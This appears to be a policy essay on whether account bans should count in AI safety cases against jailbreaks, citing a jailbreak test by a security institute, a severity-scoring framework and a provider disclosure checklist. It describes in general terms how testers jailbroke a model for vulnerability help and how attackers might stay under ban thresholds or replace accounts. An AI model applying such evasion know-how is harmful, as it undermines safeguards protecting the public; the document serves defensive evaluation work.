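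Tests of Claude Fable 5 also suggest that short answers are easier to extract than complete projects. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two days, testers could get the model to take several malicious steps in a row but never completed a long malicious task. The institute cautions that the time taken doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are.

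The safety-case paper acknowledges that its argument is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm. I would give bans no credit when one short answer could be catastrophic. For a project that takes weeks, I would give bans credit for any measured delay they cause people with little money. I would do the same for organised groups only if the provider can show that it finds and closes their linked accounts.

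### Severity scores and company frameworks

Anthropic's 2026 draft framework for rating cyber jailbreaks has levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up scores on four measures to get a level, which they can then raise but not lower.

| Measure | High score | Connection with bans |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up even experts | None |
| Breadth | Works on many kinds of attack | Indirect: an attacker can reuse one jailbreak instead of searching again |
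| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try | Indirect: retries lower the score and may also bring flags |
| Discoverability | Already public or easy to find | None |

"Discoverability" measures how easily attackers can obtain the technique, not whether the provider would detect them using it. Two jailbreaks that each fail 50 times could get the same score even if one draws 50 flags and the other draws none.

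The effort of developing a jailbreak affects its score less once somebody has done the work. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the technique, so a jailbreak that took 660,000 queries to develop could still score high on that measure if it then worked immediately. Its discoverability score would be low while it stayed secret and high once somebody published it.

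Leaving bans out makes sense for a scale meant to show how urgently a jailbreak needs fixing, because the provider's ban rules may change while the weakness remains. The framework also lets assessors raise the level for a single sufficiently severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and compares the system with CVSS, a common scale for rating software flaws.

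Company documents such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mention account action but don't specify how much risk it removes. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Magic, a company that develops coding models, gives training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its outputs as examples of safeguards for deployed models. Magic adds that it will probably need other safeguards, so leaving bans out of its examples doesn't mean it has ruled them out.

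### A checklist for readers

A provider that relies on bans in a safety argument should disclose:

- the harm in question, and how many answers it requires
- the attacker's assumed money, skill and number of accounts
- the share of failures and successes that it flags, the number of flags that closes an account, and the delay before it acts
- which customers it monitors, including those who store their own data or buy through a cloud platform, and how long it keeps their histories
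- the time and money needed to replace an account, and how it measured them
- how many honest customers the same rules would ban
- the date and version of the rules it tested

The provider has a good reason not to publish the exact number of flags that triggers a ban, because an attacker could stop just short of it. It can instead give the number to an independent auditor, who can publish whether the provider's claim about bans holds.

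The provider should report three results without enforcement: the success rate on the first try, the success rate within a larger stated number of tries, and the uplift estimate with the time lost to bans set to zero. In the worked example, the provider would report an uplift of 2.3 next to the 1.1 it calculated with bans. If the risk is below the limit only with bans, the safety argument depends on them, and the provider should support it with a test on ordinary and exempt accounts.

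Any of these would void the claim until the provider tests or calculates again:

- Enforcement staff knew which accounts belonged to the testers.
- The provider has loosened its ban rules, identity checks or monitoring since the test.
- Replacement accounts have become much cheaper or quicker to get.
- Someone has released a universal jailbreak, and the provider has missed its deadline for responding.
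- A newer model can give the same harmful help in far fewer answers.
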